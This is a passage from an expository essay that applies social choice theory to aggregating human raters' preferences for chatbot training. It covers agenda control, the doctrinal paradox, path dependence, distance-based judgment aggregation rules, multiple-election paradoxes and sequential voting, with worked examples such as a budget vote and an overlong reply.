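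Even without a Condorcet winner, moving the outcome away from the centre is hard. Feld, Grofman and Miller analyse this in *Limits on Agenda Control* using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. A median line has at least half of the voters' ideal points on each side, counting those on the line itself. One vote can move the outcome further from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's diameter. For Ana, Ben and Chloe's ideal points, the diameter is about 5.9 units, which is why the chair needed several votes to make everyone worse off. Votes towards the centre are much easier to win, so Feld and colleagues expect plausible agendas to end there.

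Voting rules can also make a result stable when preferences alone would not. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered votes on one dimension at a time. If the three raters could change only formality or only length in any one vote, they would settle at (0, 0), which happens to be exactly what Ana wants. Ana and Chloe would block a more formal reply, and Ana and Ben would block a longer one. Ben and Chloe would both prefer (4, 4), but they could not vote to change both dimensions at once.

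Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton also show that when committee members themselves form the agenda and reach an equilibrium, the possible outcomes of the amendment procedure are the same ones Banks identified, a much narrower range than the chaos theorems suggest. But a rater comparing two chatbot answers, unlike a committee member, normally can't see the agenda or propose changes to it.

### Who sets the agenda for a model

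Ordinary preference training pools comparisons without eliminating the losers. The amendment procedure therefore applies directly only if raters vote live or a developer runs a knockout among drafts. Still, developers make several choices that a committee chair would make.

The result depends on which answers the raters see. As Conitzer and colleagues describe, these may be handwritten or sampled from a model, and an answer that never appears cannot win. Near-duplicates can also change the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, each gets 26% of first choices, and the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. Samples from the same model are often very similar, so this could easily happen with chatbot answers. Which pairs the raters compare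 also affects a fitted reward model, as a later section explains.

Developers also choose where to divide a conversation. Conitzer and colleagues note that raters could judge single responses or whole dialogues. Suppose that the assistant settles one question about the colleague before going into details, and that the raters foresee what each reply will lead to.

| The question settled first | If yes | If no | Result |
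|---|---|---|---|
| Should she act now? | Talk | Wait | Wait |
| Should she involve her manager? | Report | Wait | Report |
| Should she confront her colleague? | Talk | Report | Talk |

For example, if the answer to the first question is yes, Talk and Report remain, and Talk would win. Ben and Chloe prefer Wait to Talk, so they vote no. All three opening questions are sensible, but each leads to different advice. Judging complete conversations would not remove the cycle, but it would at least keep the opening question from deciding the advice without anyone noticing.

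Real raters who compare two replies at one turn rarely know what the next comparison will be, so they cannot take it into account when they vote. This makes them closer to McKelvey's sincere voters than to the sophisticated ones. The developer who chooses the comparisons may have no particular result in mind, but an accidental order can decide between answers in a cycle just as a deliberate one can.

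The starting draft also affects the result. In constitutional AI, where written principles replace some human feedback, a model revises its draft repeatedly, each time to fit a principle drawn from a list. The last revision becomes training data. Each draft builds on the one before, as in the amendment procedure, but nobody votes on whether to keep the earlier draft. If one principle calls for candour and another for tact, the one drawn last may have more influence on the final wording.

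Raters who cannot foresee the next comparison can still misreport their view of the current one. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the rater's own 3. The median stays at 6 whatever the rater reports.

The median protects against dishonest scoring only if raters care about the score itself rather than which answer wins. Suppose one rater's honest scores are 6 for answer A and 7 for answer B. The other two raters give A scores of 4 and 9, and B scores of 3 and 5. The medians are 6 for A and 5 for B, so A wins. If the first rater gives A a 0 instead, A's median falls to 4 and B, the rater's preferred answer, wins.

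### When the order changes the raters' judgments

In all the examples so far, the raters' preferences stay fixed while the procedure changes, but the order in which people see options can also change their judgments. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models voters who see options one at a time and approve an option if it is acceptable and better than everything they have already seen. A good option seen early can therefore stop a voter from approving later acceptable ones, although her underlying ranking stays the same.

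In an example from Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, two voters prefer option a, three prefer option b, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, they approve only that, and b wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees a first, all five approve a and only three go on to approve b, so a wins by five to three. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that the order of presentation can change the result under any rule based on such approvals, unless the rule always returns the same result. An organiser can sometimes exploit this with only limited information about the voters.

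The model simplifies how voters behave, but experimental and field evidence supports the effect behind it. The closest evidence that Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite comes from a setting where chance largely determined which candidates each evaluator saw. Evaluators judged a candidate more harshly when the other candidates they saw were better. If raters do the same with chatbot answers, a decent answer will get a lower rating after an excellent one than after a poor one.

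Showing each rater the options in a random order removes a consistent advantage for any one position, but it does not make a small panel reliable. In the five-voter example, b would get four approvals on average and a 3.5, but b would win outright only half the time. The two would tie 31% of the time, and a would win the remaining 19%.

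## Path dependence when decisions are logically linked

When raters answer a series of yes-or-no questions, the order matters if some answers restrict others. The standard example is a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. They must decide whether there was a binding contract (P), whether the defendant broke a promise (Q), and whether the defendant is liable (R). All three accept that the defendant is liable exactly when P and Q are both true.

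| | P: binding contract | Q: broken promise | R: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict one another even though each judge's answers are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit used the name "discursive dilemma" for the general problem, which can arise in any group that votes on logically connected statements. A court that votes on P and Q and derives R from the results will find the defendant liable, while a court that votes only on R will not.

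### Letting earlier decisions bind later ones

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies groups that decide on logically connected statements one at a time. A group's disposition on a statement is the verdict it would reach on that statement alone, for example by majority vote. If the group's earlier decisions already imply an answer, it adopts that answer. Otherwise it follows its disposition, so it never contradicts itself. List calls this giving priority to the past, and suggests that a group might do it to follow precedent, to keep its credibility, or because reversing a decision would cost too much.

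List's main example, a version of one by Pettit, is a three-member government considering four proposals. The members agree that the government can afford any two of the three proposed spending increases without raising taxes, but not all three.

| | Education up | Health care up | Defence up | Taxes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
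| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The government votes on one proposal a month and sticks to what it has decided.

| Month | Tax first | Spending first |
|---|---|---|
| January | Taxes: no (3–0) | Education: yes (2–1) |
| February | Education: yes (2–1) | Health care: yes (2–1) |
| March | Health care: yes (2–1) | Defence: yes (2–1) |
| April | Defence: a majority wants it, but the money has run out, so no | Taxes: all three say no, but the spending requires it, so yes |

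The members hold the same views in both columns. If they vote on tax first, they get two spending increases and no tax rise. If they vote on spending first, they get three increases and a tax rise that every member opposes, which violates unanimity. With these members, the majority is always overruled on the last proposal, so the government could end up with any of four budgets, depending on which proposal comes last. Requiring later decisions to be consistent with earlier ones prevents a contradiction, but the order still determines which majority is overruled.

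The members can exploit this too. Suppose Member 3 cares most about defence and the government votes on tax first. In March she can vote against health care, which she supports, so that it fails by two votes to one. That leaves money for defence, which passes in April. List proved that, under majority voting, such a misreport can benefit a member only if the order of the votes could have changed the result.

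Suppose that a government aide asks an assistant to draft this budget over four turns, one proposal per turn. Three raters with the members' views vote on the reply at each turn, and the winning reply becomes part of the conversation. If the aide begins with taxes, the assistant rules out a tax rise and, in the last turn, rejects the defence increase. If she ends with taxes, the assistant has already promised three increases, and only a tax rise fits with them. If the raters judged that last turn without considering the earlier ones, the assistant would promise three increases and no tax rise, which are incompatible. Ordinary text generation does not rule this out, because no separate step checks new commitments against old ones.

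Raters who read the whole conversation might well accept the tax rise as the only honest reply left, which amounts to List's procedure. The assistant could instead admit that three increases are too many. List mentions a rule of this kind, priority to the present, under which a group keeps its latest disposition and revises earlier decisions. This rule would avoid the tax rise here, but someone would still have to choose which increase to drop.

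### When the order can reverse a verdict

List proved that deciding in two different orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a statement exactly when some of the statements the group is disposed to accept imply it and others imply its negation. In the budget example, the three majorities for higher spending imply a tax rise, given what the government can afford, but a majority votes against one.

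If some of the group's dispositions imply yes and others imply no, the group will answer yes if it considers the first set first, and no if it considers the second set first. The converse holds because everything the group accepts either matches a disposition or follows from dispositions it has already accepted. So if one order ends in yes and another in no, some of the group's dispositions must imply yes and others no.

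The theorem also applies to individuals. List imagines someone who is inclined to accept four statements: young people should be free to plan their own lives after school; if so, compulsory national service is not justifiable; national service reduces youth crime; and if so, it is justifiable. He concludes that national service is not justifiable if he considers freedom first, but that it is if he considers crime first. Order effects in an assistant, like contradictions, may therefore come from a single inconsistent rater.

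An individual can avoid path dependence by being consistent, but List proved that a group can be path-dependent even when all its members are consistent. If a rule treats all members alike and applies the same test to each statement separately, and the procedure has to settle every question, then the order of decisions will change the result for some combination of individually consistent judgments.

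The rule treats judges alike and statements alike, so only the number of votes for a statement matters. In the court example, P, Q and "not liable" have two votes each, and their opposites have one each.

- If two votes are enough and one is not, the court accepts P, Q and "not liable", which is a contradiction.
- If one vote is enough and two are not, the court accepts that there was no contract and no broken promise, but that the defendant is liable.
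- If both are enough, the court accepts every statement and its opposite.
- If neither is enough, the court decides nothing.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It can follow a single consistent member on everything, or it can require more than a simple majority. List shows that with m separate questions, contradictions cannot arise if a statement needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the members. Fewer than 1/m of them then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member is consistent. But a higher threshold can leave questions undecided. The court has three questions, so a statement would need the support of more than two thirds of the three judges, which means all of them, and the court would settle none of its questions.

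Majority verdicts are also consistent if the group has an odd number of members who can stand in a row so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The majority then agrees with the middle member on every statement. This condition resembles single-peaked preferences. The three members of the government can't form such a row, because each spending increase has a different lone opponent, who would have to stand at one end, and a row has only two ends.

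### How many verdicts it takes to conflict

An order effect is worse when it overrides something on which everyone agrees. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, worked out when this can happen. They consider a list of yes-or-no issues on which some combinations of verdicts are impossible. An impossible combination is minimal if removing any one verdict makes the rest possible. Kappa (κ) is the number of verdicts in the largest minimal impossible combination.

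| Problem | A largest minimal forbidden combination | κ | Can the order change the result? | Can it override a unanimous verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If A, then B" | A yes, B no | 2 | No | No |
| The court | P yes, Q yes, R no | 3 | Yes | No |
| The budget | Three increases yes, taxes no | 4 | Yes | Yes |

In the budget example, the only impossible combination is to approve all three increases and reject the tax rise. If any one of these four verdicts is left open, the government can carry out the other three, so the combination is minimal and κ is 4.

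Nehring and colleagues prove two general results for majority voting in which earlier decisions bind later ones. If the issues constrain one another at all, the result is independent of the order of decisions for every profile exactly when κ = 2. Unanimous verdicts are never overruled, in any order or for any profile, exactly when κ ≤ 3.

Both results depend on the fact that any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If κ = 2 and the majority verdicts were inconsistent, they would include a forbidden pair, and at least one rater would hold both verdicts in that pair. No consistent rater can do so, so the majority verdicts are always consistent when κ = 2, and the order never matters. Three majorities need not have a member in common, which is why the court's majority verdicts can be inconsistent.

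When κ = 3, the overlap between majorities still prevents the group from overriding a unanimous verdict. Suppose that earlier decisions force the group to override the majority verdict on some issue. Those decisions all follow from majority verdicts that the group has accepted, so some minimal forbidden combination consists of the overridden verdict and at most two accepted majority verdicts. Because any two majorities share a member, at least one member holds all the accepted verdicts in this combination. Her judgments are consistent, so she must reject the overridden verdict, which therefore was not unanimous.

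When κ = 4, three raters are enough for a violation. Given a minimal forbidden combination of four verdicts, the first rater accepts all but the first verdict, the second all but the second, and the third all but the third. Each rater's view is consistent because the combination is minimal. The first three verdicts each have a two-to-one majority, and all three raters accept the fourth. If the group votes on the fourth issue last, it has already accepted the other three verdicts and must reject the one that all the raters share. The budget example has this structure, and the same construction works for larger combinations.

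Many everyday decisions have a κ of 4 or more. Nehring and colleagues show that this is true whenever a group has to choose a fixed number of candidates from five or more. Suppose an assistant's reply has room for exactly two of five points, and three raters vote on each point in order. All three want point 5. The first rater also wants point 1, the second wants point 2, and the third wants point 3. Points 1, 2 and 3 each lose by two votes to one, so the reply has to contain points 4 and 5, although nobody wanted point 4.

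Rankings fit the same model. Each issue is a comparison of two alternatives, and the minimal forbidden combinations are cycles, so κ equals the number of alternatives. Nehring and colleagues give an example with four alternatives and the same pattern of rankings as the earlier example with drafts W, X, Y and Z.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | a | b | c | d |
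| Rater 2 | b | c | d | a |
| Rater 3 | c | d | a | b |

Suppose the group first compares d with a, then a with b, then b with c. Majorities of two to one prefer d to a, a to b, and b to c, so the group's ranking is d, a, b, c. This ranking puts d above c, although all three raters prefer c to d. With only three alternatives, κ is 3, so majority voting can produce a cycle but cannot reverse a unanimous preference in this way.

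The problem is not limited to yes-or-no questions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but the first two multiply to 2,756 billion. Averages fail as well. Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for any problem in which a minimal inconsistency involves more than two issues, which for yes-or-no questions means a κ of 3 or more. No rule for such a problem can meet all of these conditions:

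- it accepts every profile of consistent judgments;
- it always returns a consistent result;
- it treats raters alike;
- it is neutral between two views that divide the group;
- it decides each issue only from the judgments on that issue;
- it keeps its result when another rater comes to agree with that result.

Contradictions are easier to avoid on questions of fact. Suppose the judges are independent and equally reliable, and on every issue each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating the true value and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. Dietrich and List show that as the group grows, the median verdict on each issue becomes almost certain to be right. Because the true values are consistent with each other, the contradictions disappear too. However, they call these assumptions "very unrealistic", and the result doesn't apply to the government's budget, where the members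 disagree about what to spend money on.

### Voting on principles first

One way to prevent contradictions is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusions from the results. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) analyse this premise-based procedure in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*. It is quick to compute, and the result is always consistent and complete if the premises don't constrain one another and together settle every conclusion. In the court example, it makes the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree with that conclusion.

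It can also reject a conclusion that everyone accepts. Suppose a user describes a rash, and three raters agree that she should see a doctor if it is an infection, an allergy or a reaction to a drug. The first rater thinks it is an infection, the second an allergy and the third a drug reaction. All three would send her to a doctor, but each cause has only one vote. The premise-based procedure therefore rejects all three causes, and the resulting judgment is that she doesn't need a doctor. Endriss and colleagues give the same example with abstract statements. Here κ is 4, because the largest minimal forbidden combination is no to all three causes and yes to the doctor. If the raters instead vote on the doctor first, the procedure accepts whichever cause they vote on last, even though only one rater supports it.

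Constitutional AI also starts from general statements, which are written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public choose the principles. A sample of 1,002 American adults wrote short statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Software split the participants into two groups by opinion, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. Huang and colleagues rewrote the successful statements as instructions and trained a model on them.

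*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, though the cut-off was much stricter than a bare majority. The stricter cut-off helps to prevent contradictions, for the same reason as List's supermajority rule. If both groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85% agreement in each, so at most about 15% don't agree with it. Nobody with consistent views agrees with every statement in a contradictory set, so the statements in such a set could all pass only if there were at least seven of them. Unequal support in the two groups doesn't lower that number.

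The principles can still conflict in particular cases. The public's constitution favours answers that are clear and concise, and also ones that reflect all sides of a question. Someone can sensibly endorse both, but on a complicated topic the assistant may have to sacrifice one. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left such trade-offs to the model, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Unlike P and Q, which determine whether the defendant is liable, these principles often don't determine the answer, and nobody voted on how to weigh them.

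The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution written by its developer, Anthropic, and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far models trained this way follow a specific principle.

### Looking for a safe order

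A developer who must take votes in sequence might look for an order that never overrides a unanimous verdict. Nehring and colleagues prove that such orders exist for rankings. The group compares one alternative with all the others, then a second with all those that remain, and so on, skipping any comparison that earlier results have already settled.

Suppose everyone prefers c to d. Any rater who prefers d to the first alternative must also prefer c to it, so the first round can't put d above that alternative and c below it. If c and d land on the same side, the same reasoning applies to each later round until the group compares them directly and c wins.

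In the example with four alternatives, starting with a gives the ranking c, d, a, b. Starting with b gives a, b, c, d, and starting with c gives b, c, d, a. All three rankings place c above d, but each has a different winner. Using the safe order preserves what the raters agree on, but whoever chooses the starting point determines the rest of the ranking.

No voting order for the budget avoids a unanimity violation in every case. Voting on tax first avoided one only because of the members' particular views. Here is a different profile.

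| | Taxes up | Education up | Health care up | Defence up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The government rejects the tax rise, accepts the increases for education and health care, and then has no money left for defence, which all three members wanted. Whichever proposal comes last, there is a profile like this in which everyone agrees on it and the government has to decide against them. Nehring and colleagues prove that no order avoids this when there are four or more issues and a minimal forbidden combination covers all of them, or when the task is to choose two points out of five.

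### Finding the nearest consistent set

A group can also collect all the votes before it decides anything. The distance-based rule extends the Kemeny rule from rankings to any logically linked verdicts, and picks the consistent set of verdicts that has the fewest disagreements with the raters' own.

In the original budget example, accepting all three increases and the tax rise produces six disagreements, while each member's own budget produces only four. The rule therefore rejects the tax rise but leaves a three-way tie over which increase to drop. The court example also ends in a three-way tie between the judges' views, only one of which makes the defendant liable. In both examples the result is consistent, but someone has to break the tie arbitrarily.

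The distance-based rule can even override a unanimous verdict. Suppose a larger budget covers four departments, each with three proposals on which the members split as before. Accepting all three proposals from any one department requires a tax rise, which everyone opposes. Accepting every proposal produces 15 disagreements, 12 about spending and 3 about taxes. Avoiding the tax rise means dropping one proposal from each department, which produces 16 disagreements. The rule therefore yields the tax rise.

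Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, describe a rule without this flaw. The ranked agenda rule applies the ranked pairs method to verdicts of any kind. It takes the largest majorities first, so the votes determine the order. Unanimous verdicts come first, and they can't conflict because every rater holds them all. But nobody knows which majority is largest until all the votes are in, so a group that has to fix each decision before the next vote can't use this rule.

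The result also depends on the choice of rule. Lang and colleagues give an example with 17 voters and five logically connected statements, in which the majority verdicts are inconsistent. The distance-based rule accepts all five statements, while the ranked agenda rule rejects three of them. Both results are consistent, and they match almost the same number of individual verdicts, 49 and 48 out of 85.

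Finding the nearest consistent set can also take a lot of computation. Twenty yes-or-no issues have about a million combinations of verdicts, and forty have about a trillion. Endriss and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the distance-based rule is as hard to compute as the Kemeny rule. It is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, which contains all of NP, so a method that was always fast would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Checking in advance whether a set of statements could ever produce inconsistent majorities appears to be harder still. Typical cases may be much easier. In *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023) used general-purpose logic solvers to apply several such rules to much larger problems than other recent algorithms could handle.

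For a language model, the bigger obstacle is that these rules need a complete list of the issues and the logical connections between them. Developers could write this list for a short form or a fixed set of policies, but hardly for open-ended text. Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt (2021), in *Complexity of Sequential Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, note that sequential rules are especially useful when statements arrive one by one and nobody has fixed the agenda in advance. Most conversations are like this. An assistant drafting the budget over four turns has to answer the aide's first question before she has asked her last.

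## When the value of one part depends on the others

In the budget example, some combinations of decisions were impossible because the money would run out. The parts of a text can depend on each other even when every combination is possible. For example, an assistant can write a formal or an informal reply, with or without a joke. A rater might enjoy the joke in an informal reply but find it jarring in a formal one. Her preferences are then non-separable, because her view of the joke depends on the tone. They would be separable if her view of the joke didn't depend on the tone, or her view of the tone on the joke.

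Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, consider separability a very demanding assumption, and counting the separable rankings supports them. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four replies, 8 are separable. A third yes-or-no feature makes eight replies, and only 384 of their 40,320 possible rankings are separable, less than 1%. With four features, the share falls to about one in 780,000. Real preferences aren't random rankings, so separability is surely more common than this, but it would be odd to assume it.

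### A reply that nobody wants

Suppose the reply to the user whose colleague takes credit for her work could include a list of steps, a script for the conversation and a warning about what might go wrong. Each rater wants two of the three.

| | Steps | Script | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's favourite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rater 2's favourite | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rater 3's favourite | No | Yes | Yes |
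| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The raters' favourites are YYN, YNY and NYY. A reply with all three parts, YYY, is far too long, and every rater ranks it last of the eight possible replies. If the raters vote on all three parts at once, and each votes for the parts in her favourite, every part passes by two votes to one and the assistant writes YYY, the reply they all like least.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes the underlying pattern, in which the combination that wins part by part receives the fewest votes as a combination. In its smallest example, three voters fill three offices. Each voter chooses a Republican for a different office and Democrats for the other two, so Democrats win all three offices although nobody voted for three Democrats. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that all the combinations close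 to the winner can have no votes either.

These results concern votes rather than preferences, so a combination that is nobody's first choice could still be everyone's second choice, as Brams and colleagues point out. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) showed that the outcome can be much worse when preferences are non-separable. Separate majority votes can then choose a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option in a two-way vote. They can even choose the outcome that every voter likes least, as happened with the overlong reply.

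Brams and colleagues found a mild real-world case in 1990 ballots from Los Angeles County. The winning combination on three environmental bond measures was yes, no, yes. Fewer than 6% of voters chose it, while 26% voted yes on all three and 25% voted no on all three. The ballots don't show how those voters ranked the other combinations, so it's unclear whether the result disappointed them.

A majority cycle has the same structure. Ana, Ben and Chloe each say whether Talk is better than Report, whether Report is better than Wait, and whether Wait is better than Talk. Ana answers YYN, Ben NYY and Chloe YNY. The majority answers are YYY, which form a cycle. Brams and colleagues prove that every majority cycle is a case of their paradox in this sense. No ranking can produce YYY, so a system that checks only for consistency can detect the cycle. It would let the overlong reply through, because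 that reply contains no contradiction.

### What voting in sequence guarantees

Now suppose the raters vote on one part at a time and know the earlier results. Each rater votes for the option that keeps her favourite remaining reply available.

The steps pass by two votes to one. Rater 1 then votes yes on the script and Rater 2 votes no. Rater 3 can no longer have her favourite, NYY. Suppose she likes YYN best of the remaining replies. She then votes yes, and the script passes. The last vote is between YYY and YYN. All three raters prefer YYN, so they leave out the warning. If Rater 3 had liked YNY best instead, the result would have been YNY. The raters can't end up with YYY whatever happens in the first two votes, because they would all vote against it in the last one.

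Step-by-step aggregation has an advantage over separate votes taken all at once. Lacy and Niou show that voting in sequence never selects a Condorcet loser, or an outcome that everyone ranks last. Leaving ties aside, the final outcome has just won a majority vote against the outcome that differs from it only in the last part, so it beats at least one alternative.

The sequence guarantees only that one victory. The smallest version of an example by Lang and Xia has the same three favourites but different rankings below them.

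| | From best to worst |
|---|---|
| Rater 1 | YYN, NNN, four others, YNY, YYY |
| Rater 2 | YNY, NNN, four others, YYY, YYN |
| Rater 3 | NYY, NNN, NYN, NNY, YYY, YYN, YNN, YNY |

Raters 1 and 2 vote for the first part, each hoping for her favourite. Rater 3's best remaining reply is YYY, so she joins Rater 1 in voting for the second part. In the last vote, Raters 2 and 3 prefer YYY to YYN. The result is YYY, which loses to every other reply except YYN. All three raters prefer any of the four replies that start with N to YYY. Unlike the unanimity violations in the budget example, this violation occurs without any logical constraint.

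The first vote caused this bad result, and the raters would have avoided it if they had looked ahead. If they include the first part, a majority will then choose YNN over YYY. If they leave it out, they will end up with NNN. All three prefer NNN to YNN, so raters who worked this out would leave out the first part and get NNN, which each of them ranks second.

### A shared order of dependence

In these examples the raters have to guess what will happen later. Lang and Xia show that they don't have to if the parts can be put in an order, the same for all raters, in which each rater's view of a part depends only on the parts before it. The rater who likes jokes only in informal replies satisfies this condition if the vote on tone comes first and her view of the tone doesn't depend on whether there will be a joke. Once she knows the tone, she knows whether she wants a joke. Of the 24 rankings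 of the four replies, 12 fit this order, compared with the 8 that are separable.

When the condition holds, each vote has a clear meaning, and any other order that respects the dependencies gives the same result. Majority voting in sequence also finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the outcome that differs from it only in the first part. The condition means those raters prefer its first part whatever is chosen later, so that part wins the first vote. The same argument applies to the second part, and so on.

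If there is no Condorcet winner, everybody can still regret the result, even with separable preferences. Suppose the three raters have the same favourites as before, but now each gives a reply one point for each of the two parts she wants and three points for leaving out the part she doesn't want. Every part passes by two votes to one, in any order. Each rater gives YYY two points and NNN three, so they would all have preferred a reply with none of the parts. The votes ignore how much each rater cares about each part. Lang and Xia cite a proof by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Lewis Kornhauser that, with three or more parts, any voting rule that decides each part separately can produce such a result unless one voter dictates everything.

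### Whether text fits the condition

A model writes from beginning to end, so the order is fixed. The condition then requires that no rater's view of an opening depends on what follows. This is plausible for a few large choices, such as which language to answer in. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) gives the example of a diner who chooses meat or fish first and then a wine to go with it, but describes the requirement of a shared order as quite restrictive.

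Most openings don't fit it. "There are three reasons" is a good start only if three good reasons follow. Lang and Xia describe a voter whose favourite outcome is YYY, but who ranks all four outcomes that start with N above the other three that start with Y. A rater might feel this way about opening with the set-up to a joke, liking it best if the next two lines work but preferring no joke if either fails. Lang and Xia say only a great optimist would vote yes in their voter's position, unless she had reason to expect the rest to go her way. The difficulty is greater with single tokens, because hardly anyone has a view on whether a reply should begin with "You" or "It" independent of what comes next.

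The dependency can also run in opposite directions for different raters. One rater wants the joke only if the tone is informal, while another accepts an informal tone only if there is a joke. Whichever part they judge first, one of them has to guess how the other part will turn out.

Lang and Xia propose combining parts that depend on each other and voting on them together. The two raters would then choose among all four combinations of tone and joke. Any group of raters can satisfy the condition if the combined parts are large enough, because in the extreme case the whole text is a single part, which is whole-outcome aggregation. The condition is therefore useful as a guide to where a step should end. For example, a set-up and its punchline should be in the same step, as should a claim and its reasons.

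But larger steps, like complete statements, have many more possible versions to compare. Lukasiewicz and Malizia studied voting on complete outcomes when each person states only short conditional rules, such as white wine with fish. Voting this way avoids the paradoxes that come from deciding part by part, and it needs no shared order. However, even checking whether a majority's rules imply that one outcome is better than another is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. Checking whether an outcome beats all the others is harder still.

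### Raters who look ahead

Foresight helped the three raters in Lang and Xia's example, but it can also lead to very bad results. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, studied majority votes on a series of yes-or-no issues. They assumed that each voter ranks all the outcomes without ties, knows the order of the votes and everyone else's ranking, and knows that all the others vote strategically. The voters work backwards from the last vote, as in the earlier examples of sophisticated voting.

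This amounts to a knockout tournament among all possible outcomes. With ten issues there are 1,024 outcomes, and the winner needs to win only ten contests. Xia and colleagues prove that with p issues and at least 2p² + 1 voters, the winner can be an outcome that every voter ranks ⌊p/2 + 2⌋ places from the bottom or lower (the brackets mean rounding down). For ten issues and 201 voters, that is seventh from the bottom. In the rankings they construct, every voter prefers the same 969 other outcomes to the winner.

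This is because the winner has to win only ten contests, each of which takes just 101 of the 201 votes. With that minimum in every contest, the average voter prefers the winner to just over five of the ten outcomes it defeats. At least one voter must therefore prefer it to six or more, which puts it seventh from the bottom or higher in that voter's ranking. The procedure doesn't require the winner to beat any other outcome, and nearly all the others can be better for everyone.

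With four or more issues and enough voters, some sets of rankings allow any possible outcome to win, depending on the order in which the issues are decided. Choosing the order at random doesn't reliably prevent bad outcomes. Xia and colleagues also construct rankings for which the same bad outcome wins in every order. With ten issues and at least 2,048 voters, that outcome can be among every voter's twelve lowest-ranked.

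They then asked which kinds of preferences would prevent this. The table gives the worst case for ten issues, which is the lowest rank the winner can get from the voter who likes it most. Ranks count up from the bottom, so a voter's favourite would be 1,024. Where there are two numbers, the exact worst case lies between them.

| Voters' preferences | Sincere voting | Strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
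| Any strict rankings | Not always well defined | 7 |
| Each issue depends only on earlier ones | 32 to 64 | 7 to 10 |
| Separable | 32 to 64 | 32 to 64 |
| Lexicographic | 769 | 769 |

Under lexicographic preferences, which satisfy Lang and Xia's condition, each issue matters more than all the later ones combined. Strategic voters then have no reason to vote differently from sincere ones. At least one voter ranks the winner in the top quarter, and at least half of the voters rank it in the top half. Separable preferences reduce the problem but don't remove it.

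Lang and Xia's condition alone gives strategic voters almost no protection, because they don't necessarily vote for what they want at each step. In an example from Xia and colleagues, three residents vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. One wants both, and wants each whether or not the other is built. But she knows that if the pool passes, her neighbours will reject the tennis court, which she wants more than the pool. So she votes against the pool, and the residents build only the tennis court. If everyone had voted sincerely, they would have built only the pool.

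Raters of text are unlikely to have lexicographic preferences about tokens, since they would have to care more about the first word than about the rest of the answer. The assumption is more reasonable for a few large decisions, such as whether to help at all and then how. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and Xia and colleagues don't estimate how often such rankings occur. Human raters don't know one another's complete rankings, but a system that predicts every rater's ranking and calculates strategic votes from those predictions would come much closer to the theorem's assumptions.

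Voting on complete outcomes can avoid these extremes, depending on the voting rule. Xia and colleagues show that, with sincere votes, a plurality vote followed by a runoff between the top two always picks at least one voter's favourite. Under the Borda count, at least one voter ranks the winner near the middle or higher. But the maximin rule, which picks the outcome whose worst result in two-way votes is best, can choose one that every voter ranks in their bottom three.

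## Inconsistency over time when step rewards are pooled

The raters discussed so far have mostly voted. A developer can instead ask them to score each step and average the scores, which avoids majority cycles. But the scores are given at different times, and raters may disagree about how much later scores should count.

Reinforcement learning usually handles delay with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of waiting. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 after a one-step wait and 8.1 after two. A lower factor means less patience. A rater who always uses the same factor is time-consistent, meaning that the plan she judges best today will still seem best to her when the time comes to carry it out, unless she learns something new.

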